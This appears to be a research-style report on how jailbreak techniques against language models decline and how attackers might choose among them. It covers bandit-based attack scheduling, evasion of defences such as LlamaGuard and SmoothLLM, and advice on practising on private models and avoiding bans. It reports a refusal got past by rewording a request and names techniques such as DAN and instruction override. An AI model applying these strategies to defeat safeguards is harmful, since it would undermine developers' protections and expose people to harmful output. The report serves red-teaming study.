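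The models in this study have only a billion parameters each. The software that labelled their replies missed many refusals, but the researchers' own labels for four models showed the same pattern. If this pattern also holds for large commercial models, an attacker facing an unfamiliar model would do better to try several good techniques than to rely on one favourite.

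## When does a popular technique stop paying, and do attackers leave it?

An attacker who returns to a service after an update has much the same problem as one who moves to a different model, because a technique that worked before may now fail. People often call such a technique dead or saturated, but they can mean at least four things by this, and a technique that is dead in one sense may still be useful in another.

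| What has happened | Evidence that would show it | Who can still use the technique |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has blocked a text | The exact text stops working after an update, even when sent many times, while reworded versions still work | Anyone able to reword it |
| The developer has blocked a whole family | Fresh texts by skilled attackers do no better than asking directly | Nobody, on that model |
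| A finding is a duplicate | A contest or bounty programme turns down a working attack because somebody reported it earlier | Anyone who wants the output rather than the reward |
| New variants add no new successes | The number of different requests or models broken stops rising as attackers add variants | Anyone satisfied with what the existing variants can do |

Sending a text once isn't enough to show that a model blocks it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 responses to each request without changing the wording. The success rate was 50% even under the stricter of two judging methods. Showing that a developer has blocked a whole family of techniques is harder, because a tester who writes five poor role-play prompts could wrongly conclude that role-play no longer works.

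The fourth sense, in which new variants stop unlocking new requests, is easy to confuse with a low success rate. Suppose one role-play text gets answers to 30 out of 100 forbidden requests, and a second gets answers to 28, including 25 that the first had already unlocked. The second text adds only three requests. If a tenth text adds none, the family is exhausted for a researcher who wants to reach all 100 requests, even though each text still works about 30% of the time. Gray Swan's competition counted repeated breaks, so its nearly straight line of total successes can't rule out this kind of exhaustion.

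### Ten months of jailbreaks, mostly simulated

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how universal jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. They wanted to know how quickly a detector, a program that flags jailbreak prompts, would go out of date. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated.

About three quarters of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, the website whose early prompts Liu and colleagues examined. Logged-in users could vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to reconstruct the votes for 76 prompts. They treated the day a prompt received the most net votes as the day it appeared, and ignored everything before that, so people may have been using a prompt for weeks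 before that day.

The archived pages don't show which prompts people used, so the researchers simulated this. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random, assuming that novices and experienced users each made half the choices on average. They also assumed that novices pick a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, and experienced users with probability proportional to how fast it is gaining votes. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks, an average of about 40 copies of each prompt, and the researchers attached a different forbidden request to each copy.

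A chart of these draws shows some prompts becoming dominant as others decline. The rule would produce such a pattern whatever attackers did, so the chart isn't evidence that they switched. Suppose prompt A has 900 net votes and is no longer gaining any, while prompt B has 100 and is rising. Simulated novices choose A 90% of the time and simulated experts always choose B, so A gets 45% of the draws. A would get the same share whether everyone had dropped it the week before or everyone still used it and had no reason to vote again. The rule also assumes that people choose prompts that are popular, trending or known to work, so the data can't be used to test whether they do.

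The other 900 or so jailbreaks are real posts from Shen and colleagues' collection, plus 54 that Piet and colleagues found in ordinary chatbot conversations. These are better evidence of what circulated and when. But the researchers kept only prompts that worked in a single message and could be used with any forbidden request, and they removed more than 1,000 role-plays written for one purpose. Single-purpose jailbreaks, and those that steer a model gradually over several messages, may have changed faster or slower.

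### How quickly a detector went out of date

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% about nine months later. They compared it with a detector they retrained every week, setting both to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000 by mistake. Over the whole period, the first detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. In the last month, the figures were 5.5% and 0.3%.

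Each week, the retrained detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added these labels to its training data as if they were correct. When they started with a month of human-labelled data, retraining on human labels instead did no better. When they started with only one week, and allowed three false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts, the detector retrained on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for one retrained on human labels.

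At the end of 2023, a detector trained on only the earliest prompts still recognised about 19 in 20 prompts. This suggests that the later prompts were mostly variations on the earlier ones. But the simulation exaggerates the continuity, because it kept drawing old prompts with many votes for months.

The detector's errors also don't show which jailbreaks still worked. A detector can flag a prompt that ChatGPT has been refusing for months, or miss one that never worked. Piet and colleagues say that jailbreaks evolved because developers trained their models to resist the known ones. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often jailbreaks succeeded on the live models over time.

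The retraining method also depended on attacks changing gradually. When the researchers tested attacks from two kinds of automated search that weren't in the dataset, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful replies. A second system, which took suspicious prompts apart and tested them with ten other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%. A developer who relies on the retrained detector could see its miss rate stay low after some attackers had moved to a family of attacks it can't recognise.

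### Famous texts weakened, but storytelling still worked

By late 2024, DAN had become a poor choice on popular chatbots, while other ways of getting a model to pretend still worked well. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 products for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, with results current to 10 November 2024. Its researchers wrote five prompts for each technique and goal, sent each prompt five times to every product, and checked the replies by hand.

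DAN succeeded between 7.5% and 9.2% of the time, depending on the goal. Prompts that gave the model another character, such as an unethical scientist, succeeded 48.5% to 69.9% of the time, and prompts that hid the request in a story succeeded 52.1% to 73.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues would have counted all three as pretending. Developers had apparently made DAN, a famous form of pretending, much less effective without blocking pretending in general.

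Unit 42 had no earlier test of the same prompts on the same products, so it inferred DAN's decline from the technique's past reputation. The company also sells protection against such attacks, and five prompts are a small sample of a family as varied as storytelling. But the gap between DAN and the other two techniques is so large that slightly different prompts probably wouldn't remove it.

The same tests show why an attacker might keep a technique that nearly always fails. Asking a model to repeat one word or letter thousands of times once made popular models reveal pieces of their training data. In these tests, it succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts to extract such data, or about 10 of 425. Unit 42 found only one vulnerable product. If all the successes came from that product, the technique worked there in about 10 of 25 attempts, or 40%, and never on the other 16 products.

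Instruction override, probably the oldest technique, still revealed a product's hidden instructions in 9.9% of attempts, while no other single-message technique revealed any.

### Tests on 2026 models

Fixed templates have become much weaker on the newest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* now covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the reply was harmful.

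| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including encodings, splitting and DAN | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion in one message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that revises prompts after seeing replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates changed every request in one of six set ways. The table combines all six, so one of them could have worked better than the average. But even if DAN, one of the six, had produced every success on Opus 4.8, its success rate would have been only about 1%. On average, a success took about 590 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 2,800 on Fable 5. Few people would make that many attempts by hand, but a program could.

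These results are good evidence that Anthropic has blocked well-known templates, but weaker evidence that it has blocked the families they belong to. The persuasion attack also uses role-play, along with appeals to authority and hypothetical questions, but an attacker model writes new wording for each request. Results for off-the-shelf encodings are also weak evidence about encodings that a specialist designs for a particular target, since most of the jailbreaks in the set from experienced red-teamers used ciphers.

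Persuasion may even have become effective again. It worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, so an attacker who gave it up after trying Fable 5 would have missed the increase. But the two tests used different attacker models, and the newer one may have written better prompts. Fable 5 also failed to reply more often. Among attempts that got a reply, persuasion's success rate rose from 0.69% on Fable 5 to 9.50% on Fable 5.1, while the search attack's rose only from 9.7% to 12.1%. A better attacker model would probably have helped both methods, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase in persuasion. Running the newer attacker model against Fable 5 would show how much it contributed, but no one has run that test.

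The search attack also gives some evidence of diminishing returns from new variants. It had up to three rounds to revise its prompts, and 364 of its 670 recorded first successes on Fable 5.1 came in the first round. But the easiest requests succeed first, leaving the harder ones for later rounds, so returns would diminish even if the revised prompts were just as good as the originals.

Other models show a similar decline. *JailMeter* (2026) reports tests of 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, all scored by the same automated judge. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, but only because they couldn't follow the attacker's complicated instructions.

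Some of the 11 methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, though not necessarily because developers had blocked them. Rewriting or splitting up a request can change its meaning, so the model answers a different, less harmful question. The original researchers may have counted such an answer as a success, while the newer judge counted it as a failure.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when a program checked the replies for certain keywords, and 2.7% when an AI judge assessed their content. If a 2023 study had used keywords and a 2026 study had used an AI judge, the technique would seem to have collapsed even if the models hadn't changed. Declines measured within a single study are therefore more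 trustworthy than comparisons between old and new papers.

Brodt and colleagues argue that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters, but that the underlying weakness remains. The tests support the claim about declining effectiveness quite well. Their only support for a lasting weakness is that researchers keep finding some way through, which may take more skill or more attempts than before.

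### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

If so, a family of attacks can keep working however many of its prompts are blocked. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that people adjust older attacks or combine them into stronger ones. They classify an attack by how it searches for a prompt and how it packages the forbidden request. There are four kinds of search, from writing a single prompt to revising it after each reply, and five kinds of packaging, including rewording, fiction, encoding and a mixture of the other kinds, which gives 20 combinations. A researcher can take a well-known fictional setting, add a different search method and publish the result as a new jailbreak.

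Fang and colleagues used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working programs, and on average 82.5% of the code in each program was shared. The shared code mostly handles routine work that any attack needs, such as sending messages to models and saving the replies, so the figure doesn't mean that 82.5% of the ideas are old.

The 30 programs show how easily an old technique can return. The agents took 28 minutes per paper on average. When the researchers matched the original conditions, including the target model where possible, the success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with about as many increases as decreases. An attack stops working when somebody changes the target, not merely because time passes or other people use it. Even then, it may still work on a service that runs an older model.

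Some researchers think that recombining known attacks has little scientific value. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which researchers competed for slightly better scores. He sees little point in inventing another fictional scenario or code, because researchers already know that role-play and encodings can break models. He also objects to papers that slightly change a blocked attack and show that it works again, since blocking one version of an attack is already known not to fix the underlying weakness. He points out that researchers still test defences with the original automated search method rather than its marginally better successors.

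In his post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando makes exceptions for attacks that expose a new kind of weakness, break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or apply to new kinds of systems, such as agents. Some colleagues whose replies he includes argued that small advances bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks these newcomers could usually learn more by working on something else.

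The argument is about what researchers should publish, and an attacker can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. A researcher learns little from a small change that defeats a patch, but a criminal gets a working jailbreak from it. The universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues built from published mechanisms are an example. Rando would probably count some of these as contributions too, since they defeated safeguards that companies relied on. The disagreement is mostly about whether such a demonstration is worth a paper when most specialists would have predicted the result.

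Simply rewording a request can sometimes get past a model's refusal. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the security researcher Kate Moussouris on the dispute that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. The model refused to "review the code for security issues", so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris finds it absurd to call this a jailbreak. If she is right, the model had refused a harmless request because of its wording. Otherwise, the researchers used a jailbreak technique that was hardly new.

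### Has anyone seen attackers leave?

Researchers have seen techniques weaken and new texts replace old ones, but they have mostly inferred, rather than observed, that attackers abandon techniques that stop working. The closest thing to a before-and-after observation comes from WildChat, a public collection of nearly a million chatbot conversations. Creo and colleagues found that the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which they attribute to model updates. The change was modest. Ignoring ties, a reply from after the change would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time.

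Users' own messages barely changed in toxicity or complexity over the period. If many attackers had responded to the update by switching to elaborate methods, their messages would probably have become more complex. But the researchers' measures wouldn't have detected a switch from DAN to a story of similar length and vocabulary. The study also didn't follow individual users, so some may have given up while newcomers took their place.

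A falling share of prompts or attempts is also poor evidence that attackers are leaving a technique. Suppose all 100 attackers use DAN, and then 900 others arrive who all use storytelling. DAN's share falls from 100% to 10%, though nobody has stopped using it. A technique's share can also hold steady while its users leave, if they give up jailbreaking at the same rate as everyone else.

The changing strategies in Tensor Trust suggest more strongly that attackers leave techniques that stop working, because players had a clear reason to switch once account owners learned to block an attack. But the researchers sorted only successful attacks, so players may have kept trying the old strategies and failed. Some players did reuse a family of attacks on an account after its owner had changed the defence.

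Stevens found that forum users were moving away from copying fixed prompts, which is the most direct report of attackers abandoning a practice. Many of them may still use role-play in their own words, however. The students in Rome were still trying DAN, sometimes with success.

To observe abandonment directly, researchers would need to follow the same people through successive attempts, label the technique used in each, and check whether repeated failures with a technique make people less likely to use it again. They would also need to separate people who switch techniques from people who stop attacking. Contest logs could support such a study, but the published curves combine all entrants. A company could run the same study on its chat logs, ideally around the date of an update that blocked one family of techniques but not the others.

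## How should someone with few attempts choose among known techniques?

An attacker whose favourite technique has begun to fail can keep using it or spend attempts on something less familiar. The alternative may be worse, but the attacker can only find out by trying it. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. Each technique is like a slot machine with unknown odds, and each attempt gives information only about the technique tried.

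### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Exploration means trying a technique to find out how well it works, and exploitation means using the one with the best results so far. Under a simple rule called epsilon-greedy, the attacker exploits most of the time but picks a technique at random in a fixed share of attempts, such as one in ten.

Regret measures what an attacker loses by not knowing the best technique from the start. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as *T*μ* minus the expected number of successes, where *T* is the number of attempts and μ* is the success rate of the best technique. Suppose one technique works 30% of the time and another 20%. An attacker who divides 100 attempts equally between them can expect 25 successes instead of 30, so the regret is 5. Under a good bandit rule, regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss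 per attempt shrinks towards zero.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a high success rate, because regret is measured against the best single technique. If one technique works on half of all requests and another works on the other half, an attacker who always uses the first has no regret but fails half the time. An attacker who could match the technique to each request would never fail.

Testing every technique on every request to find the best one takes *n* × *T* attempts for *n* techniques and *T* requests, or 100,000 attempts for 100 techniques and 1,000 requests. A bandit rule that tries one technique per request needs only 1,000. It can skip the other attempts because an attacker doesn't need a precise success rate for a bad technique. If a technique has failed on its first 20 requests, there is little reason to test it on the other 980.

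### Thirty attacks and five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering attacks when an attacker can make only a few attempts per request. The researchers used the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had rebuilt from published papers. Their targets were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemma-4-26B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 100 forbidden requests, a program put the attacks in order and ran them until one worked or five had failed. Each complete attack counted as one attempt, even if it involved several messages.

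Success@K is the share of requests for which at least one of the first K attacks works. Success@1 depends only on the first attack in the list, but Success@5 also depends on how much the attacks overlap in the requests they work on. Suppose attack A works on 50% of requests. Attack B works on 45%, but A also works on all of those. Attack C works on 30%, and A fails on half of those. B works more often than C, but trying it after A fails gains nothing. Trying C instead raises the total from 50% to 65%.

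The researchers compared four ways of ordering the attacks:

- a fixed ranking by past success rates, measured on 50 other requests
- a ranking by a language model, GPT-4o, which saw the past success rates, the request, and descriptions of the attacks and the target
- Thompson sampling, a bandit rule that starts from the past success rates and updates them after each request
- a combination of the language model's advice with feedback from earlier requests

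They also added three defences to GPT-5.2, one at a time. Backtranslation uses the model's reply to infer what the user was really asking for, which can expose a disguised request. SmoothLLM tests several slightly altered copies of a prompt, because many jailbreaks stop working after small changes. LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Each table cell gives Success@1 followed by Success@5.

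| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Fixed ranking | Advice | Thompson sampling | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% / 77% | 39% / 79% | 43.2% / 77.6% | 44% / 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 12% / 62% | 31% / 67% | 25.4% / 62.2% | 39% / 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27% / 51% | 27% / 54% | 26.2% / 54.8% | 27.6% / 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 3% / 19% | 5% / 28% | 5.4% / 25.4% | 14% / 34.6% |

Without an added defence, GPT-4o's advice raised Success@1 by three requests out of 100 and Success@5 by two, which could easily be chance. The gain under Backtranslation, from 12% to 31% on the first attempt, is much more convincing. GPT-4o's instructions described the target model but not the defence, so the gain probably came from matching attacks to requests. The instructions also included a rule against putting similar attacks next to each other at the top, which helps with the overlap problem.

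Feedback was most useful where a defence had made the old ranking wrong. Under LlamaGuard, the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the best. Following the fixed ranking broke 19% of requests within three attempts, and the fourth and fifth attempts added nothing. Combining advice with feedback nearly doubled that rate.

Thompson sampling had less consistent results. Under Backtranslation, it doubled the first-attempt success rate but made almost no difference to the success rate within five attempts. Under SmoothLLM, the choice of ordering hardly mattered. On the other two models, which had no added defences, Thompson sampling did worse than the fixed ranking on the first attempt (86.2% against 92% on DeepSeek, and 49.8% against 59% on Gemma). Past success rates were already a good guide to these models, so exploring mostly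 wasted attempts.

The researchers also tested Thompson sampling without any past success rates. On GPT-5.2, it still broke 40% of requests on the first attempt and 64% within five, compared with 5% and 19% for a random order. But the random order is an unreliable baseline. On DeepSeek, the random order broke 15% of requests with one attack and 72% with three. If the program had reshuffled the attacks for each request, three attacks could have broken at most about three times as many requests as one, or 45%. The researchers probably used a single shuffle that happened to start with a weak attack, so the size of the improvement depends partly on luck.

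### Few attempts per request, but many in total

The methods are limited to five attempts per request, but they rely on many more overall. Measuring the past success rates took 30 attacks on 50 requests, or 1,500 attempts on each model. Thompson sampling then made about 2.5 attempts per request on GPT-5.2, or roughly 250 over the whole test. The program also fixed the order of attacks before it started on a request, so a failure could only affect the order for later requests, and someone with one request and five attempts would have gained nothing from feedback.

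Someone with few attempts would do better to use success rates others have measured on the same model, and to choose a second attack that works differently from the first. A language model can help with this without using up attempts on the target. Its advice took nearly 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) per request on GPT-5.2, about three and a half times as many as the attacks themselves. The service had stored about 90% of that text from earlier requests, and stored text usually costs less. For someone whose account might be closed, the advice would often be worth the extra cost.

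### When to give up on a favourite

Thompson sampling represents the likely success rate of each attack by a Beta distribution, a curve over all the rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine the curve: α, which rises by one with each success, and β, which rises by one with each failure. Its average is α/(α + β). The scheduling study sets the starting values from an attack's past success rate *p*:

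α = κ*p* + ε

β = κ(1 − *p*) + ε

Here κ is the weight given to the past record, and ε keeps both numbers above zero, so that an attack with no past successes still has a chance. The researchers set κ = 5 and ε = 1, so an attack's whole past record counts as five attempts, plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

Suppose a favourite attack has a past success rate of 0.6 and a rival has 0.3. The favourite starts with α = 4 and β = 3, for an average of 4/7, or 0.571. The rival starts with α = 2.5 and β = 4.5, for an average of 2.5/7, or 0.357. If the favourite then fails four times in a row, its average falls to 4/11, or 0.364, still just above the rival's. A fifth failure lowers it to 4/12, or 0.333, below the rival's.

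The rule shifts gradually between attacks rather than switching all at once when their averages cross. Before each request, the program draws a random value from each attack's distribution and tries the attacks in order of these values. In this example, the rival comes before the favourite about 19% of the time at the start, 48% after four failures and 53% after five. An attack with few attempts has a wide distribution, so the program will sometimes draw a high value for it. This keeps the rule exploring without a separate instruction.

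If the favourite still worked 60% of the time, it would fail five times in a row only about 1% of the time, so the attacker has good reason to think something has changed. But how quickly the rule reacts depends heavily on κ. With κ = 50, the favourite would fall below the rival only after 49 straight failures. The past success rates came from 50 requests, so κ = 50 would give them their full weight, and κ = 5 discounts them by a factor of ten. Discounting them makes sense if a defence may have changed which attacks work, but it wastes good information if nothing has changed. The discounting probably helps explain why Thompson sampling fell behind the fixed ranking on DeepSeek and Gemma.

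### Learning which of 70 jailbreaks suits a model

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* examines whether a non-expert could use bandit rules to learn which known jailbreaks work on a particular model. The researchers used 70 jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models. They trained each rule on 9,036 harmful requests, usually trying one jailbreak per request, and then tested it on 1,239 new ones. Trying every jailbreak on every training request would have taken more than 630,000 attempts.

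The rules could find jailbreaks that an attacker wouldn't have guessed from their general reputation. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for one of the jailbreaks that worked best across all 15 models. Trying a single jailbreak per request worked almost as well as trying them all. When the practice requests covered different subjects from the test requests, Thompson sampling averaged 84.6%, and a rule that used the results of all 70 jailbreaks averaged 86.2%.

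Some selection rules averaged up to 97% success with five jailbreaks tried per request. But the tested models complied with about 44% of the harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the same rules would probably do much worse on a well-protected commercial service.

In the same study, the rules that received only one result per request had significantly lower success rates when they had to learn during the test itself, without the practice requests. Nine thousand attempts are far too many for someone with a small budget, but the attacker can make most of them on a different model. After practice on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, one rule succeeded 87% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version, only two percentage points less than after practice on the larger model itself. An attacker could run the smaller model privately, where failed attempts use only computing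 time.

Practising on a less similar model is riskier. The 21% transfer success rate mentioned earlier came from practising on a small Llama model and then attacking xAI's Grok. That rate varied considerably with Grok's settings and even with the time of day.

A much simpler method might do nearly as well as a bandit rule. With the same 9,000 or so attempts, an attacker could test each of the 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keep the best one. The researchers object that an unfortunate order of requests could mislead this attacker. In an order they constructed to do so, the simple method chose a jailbreak that later worked only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling achieved 67.2%. An attacker could avoid this problem by shuffling the requests. With 129 random requests per jailbreak, the measured success rates would typically be within about four percentage points of the true rates, so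 the simple method would usually find a jailbreak close to the best.

The study is good evidence that standard software can replace knowledge about which jailbreaks work on which model. But somebody still has to collect the jailbreaks, run the software and judge thousands of replies. No non-experts took part, so the study doesn't show how many people without training would manage this.

### Bandit rules in a contest

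Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025, *RedTWIZ*) used a bandit rule to choose their attacks in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams built safeguards for coding assistants and others attacked them. The attackers had a limited number of conversations with each assistant and didn't know how its safeguards worked.

The team also used simulations to compare four ways of choosing among seven attacks. Each simulation began with 200 practice conversations, divided equally among the attacks. For the next 200 conversations, one method kept dividing them equally, while the others used epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling or upper confidence bound (UCB). UCB scores each attack by its success rate so far plus a bonus, *c*√(ln *n*/*n*ᵢ), where *n* is the total number of attempts, *n*ᵢ is the number made with that attack, and *c* sets the amount of exploration. The bonus is largest for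 the attacks tried least.

Equal sharing succeeded 29% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the bandit rules succeeded between 57% and 70.5% of the time. Against the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, equal sharing succeeded 78% of the time and the bandit rules 84% to 85%. Choosing well made less difference on Llama because all seven attacks worked at least 55% of the time when attempts were shared equally. Thompson sampling did best on Claude, but the team chose UCB because it spread its attempts over more attacks and was less likely to get stuck on whatever had worked early on.

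In the contest's second tournament, UCB chose a different mix of attacks for each of the five assistants. It used one attack in 127 of 200 conversations with one assistant and in only 45 with another. The team succeeded between 15.5% and 66% of the time, depending on the assistant. Its overall score was 34.93%, up from 27.83% in the first tournament, when it had no system for choosing attacks. But the team had also gone from four attacks to seven, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing better.

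### Rules that explore too much

Some bandit rules work poorly when there are few attempts. The version of UCB in *AMT-X* (2026), an automated attack system, always tries an untested technique before it repeats a tested one. With 30 techniques and 20 attempts, it would never repeat a technique, even one that had worked. *AMT-X* reduces this problem by first limiting the choice to techniques that suit the current stage of the conversation and the kind of harm.

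The results of Ziakas and colleagues, whose system chooses among ten styles of attack, also show the drawback of exploring. With one attempt per request on GPT-4o, the system's two bandit rules succeeded 29.8% and 36.6% of the time, while a competing method that didn't adapt to the target reached 48.2%. With ten attempts, the bandit rules reached 93.3% and 85.6%, and the competing method 82.4%. The researchers counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, which can greatly overstate success rates. They acknowledge that a strict limit on attempts may stop their system from finding the best style.

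Even with more attempts, the technique a bandit rule uses most isn't necessarily the best one. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used one style for 71.3% of its attempts, but UCB used a different style most often. So at least one of them most often used a style that wasn't the best, perhaps because of a few lucky early successes.

Attackers may also have better ways to explore than a bandit rule. *ASTRA* (2025), a system for testing AI coding assistants, searches the range of possible requests in a structured way, and its developers report that this consistently performed better.

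The best rule also depends on what counts as a reward. Red-teamers usually gain little from repeating a success, so *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) adapts Thompson sampling to block each exact combination of request and tactics once it has succeeded. The program then has to look for similar combinations that might also work. There are more than 8 trillion combinations to choose from, so it considers a random 500 at a time.

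### What the models leave out

Most of these studies assume that the target stays the same while the attacker learns. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* also turned off the randomness in the models' replies, so that a prompt always got the same answer. Some of the rules it tested have mathematical guarantees that hold even if success rates change, but these guarantees only limit regret, which is the shortfall compared with always using the best single jailbreak. Suppose jailbreak A works on 60% of the first 500 requests and then stops working, while B starts to work on 60% of the next 500. Either one alone would give 300 successes, and an attacker who switched at the right moment would get 600. A rule with zero regret could therefore miss half of the possible successes. If the developer is also watching and responding to the attacker's choices, past results become even less reliable.

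The attacker also has to know whether an attack worked. Horal and colleagues trained an AI judge to recognise malicious code for their system. About 12% of the replies it flagged were harmless, and it missed a quarter of the malicious ones. Random errors like these mainly slow down learning, but errors that favour one technique can lead the attacker to the wrong choice. For example, technique A might give usable output 20% of the time, while B gives usable output 10% of the time and convincing nonsense another 20%. If the attacker can't tell the difference, B appears to work 30% of the time, and an attacker following a bandit rule will settle on B. Non-experts are especially prone to this mistake because they often can't check the answers.

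None of the bandit rules described here factors in the risk of losing an account. If each attempt carried a 0.1% risk of a ban, the chance of making 9,036 attempts on one account would be about 1 in 8,400. Bans can also change which technique is best. If technique A succeeds in 30% of attempts and leads to a ban in 10%, an attacker can expect three successes before losing the account. If technique B succeeds in 15% of attempts and leads to a ban in 1%, the attacker can expect 15. A bandit rule based only on success rates would choose A.

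The models also leave out rivals, who might report a jailbreak first or use it so much that the developer notices and blocks it.

### Do attackers choose this way?

In nearly all of these studies, software chose the techniques, so they don't show that human attackers choose as a bandit rule would. Horal's team is the closest to an exception, because people decided how to use a limited number of attempts in a real contest. But they let a program choose, perhaps because they didn't expect to choose as well themselves.

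People's observed habits fit the models only partly. Players of Tensor Trust were much more likely to reuse an attack that had beaten them, which looks like exploitation. However, most of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed relied on intuition rather than records, so they could have followed a bandit rule only roughly.

Contest logs could provide a better test. A person who judges a technique only by its last result would drop it after one failure, even if it had worked 20 times before. Someone following Thompson sampling would nearly always try it again. Both would reuse a technique that had just worked, so researchers would need to look at what the same person does after a failure, and whether that choice depends on how well the technique had worked before.

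## How do a responsive defender and rival attackers change the choice?

Bandit rules leave out the other people who affect a technique's value. Developers look for common attacks and block them, so a technique can stop working because attackers favour it. Rival attackers may also claim the reward first.

### A game with two families

Suppose a developer can concentrate its defenses on only one of two technique families at a time. Family A succeeds 60% of the time and family B 40%, but either rate falls to 10% if the developer concentrates on that family. The table gives the attacker's success rate in each case. All the numbers are invented.

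| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer concentrates on A | 10% | 40% |
| Developer concentrates on B | 60% | 10% |

This is a zero-sum game, in which every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the developer. An attacker who always uses A will succeed only 10% of the time once the developer notices. Switching permanently to B helps only until the developer does the same. The attacker can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random between the families with fixed probabilities.

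Let *p* be the probability that the attacker uses A. If the developer concentrates on A, attacks succeed at a rate of 0.1*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 − 0.3*p*. If the developer concentrates on B, the rate is 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.5*p*. The developer will pick the option with the lower success rate, so the attacker does best where the two rates are equal, at *p* = 0.375. Attacks then succeed 28.75% of the time whether the developer concentrates on A or B.

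The developer can reason in the same way. If it concentrates on A with probability *q*, A succeeds at a rate of 0.6 − 0.5*q* and B at 0.1 + 0.3*q*. Both rates equal 28.75% when *q* = 0.625. When both sides use the probabilities calculated this way, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the game is in equilibrium.

Concentrating the defence on A lowers A's success rate by 50 percentage points, while concentrating it on B lowers B's by only 30. If the attacker used both equally, the developer would always concentrate on A, and attacks would succeed 25% of the time. To make the developer indifferent between the two defences, the attacker has to use A less, in a share *p* of attacks such that 50*p* = 30(1 − *p*). The attacker therefore uses A, the stronger family, only 37.5% of the time.

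Improving A makes the attacker use it even less. If A succeeded 80% of the time when the developer concentrated on B, the attacker would use A only 30% of the time. The attacker would still gain from the improvement, because the developer would have to concentrate on A 70% of the time and leave B open more often. Attacks would succeed 31% of the time overall.

In equilibrium, A and B have the same success rate, but a researcher who looked only at usage would conclude that B was better. Individual attackers don't have to choose at random, because the developer faces the same mixture if 37.5% of attackers always use A and the rest always use B.

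All of this depends on the developer responding. If the developer gave each family half its attention and never changed, A would succeed 35% of the time and B 25%, so the attacker should always use A. Tensor Trust players behaved a little as if they expected a response, since they were less likely to reuse a text when many others were using it. But nobody has tested whether jailbreakers mix their techniques in roughly the equilibrium proportions.

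### When the defender moves first

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and responds. A developer who releases a model with a fixed filter is the leader, because attackers can test the filter for as long as their accounts last.

In the two-family game, a developer who openly concentrates on A will face only B, which succeeds 40% of the time. Concentrating on B would be worse, since A would then succeed 60% of the time. But if the developer keeps switching and attackers know only how often it concentrates on each family, it can limit their success rate to 28.75%. Keeping the current choice secret therefore lowers the attackers' success rate by 11.25 percentage points.

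*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the idea to a conversation. In each round, the defender moves first by accepting, refusing or redirecting the latest message, and the attacker reads the response before writing the next message. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 point and the defender −1, while a safe or blocked conversation gives both of them 0. In principle, the defender can find its best move by working backwards from every possible ending. In one example, the model answers a role-play request with a safer tip. This looks safe but keeps the conversation going, and the attacker gets the harmful answer by asking a follow-up question about the role.

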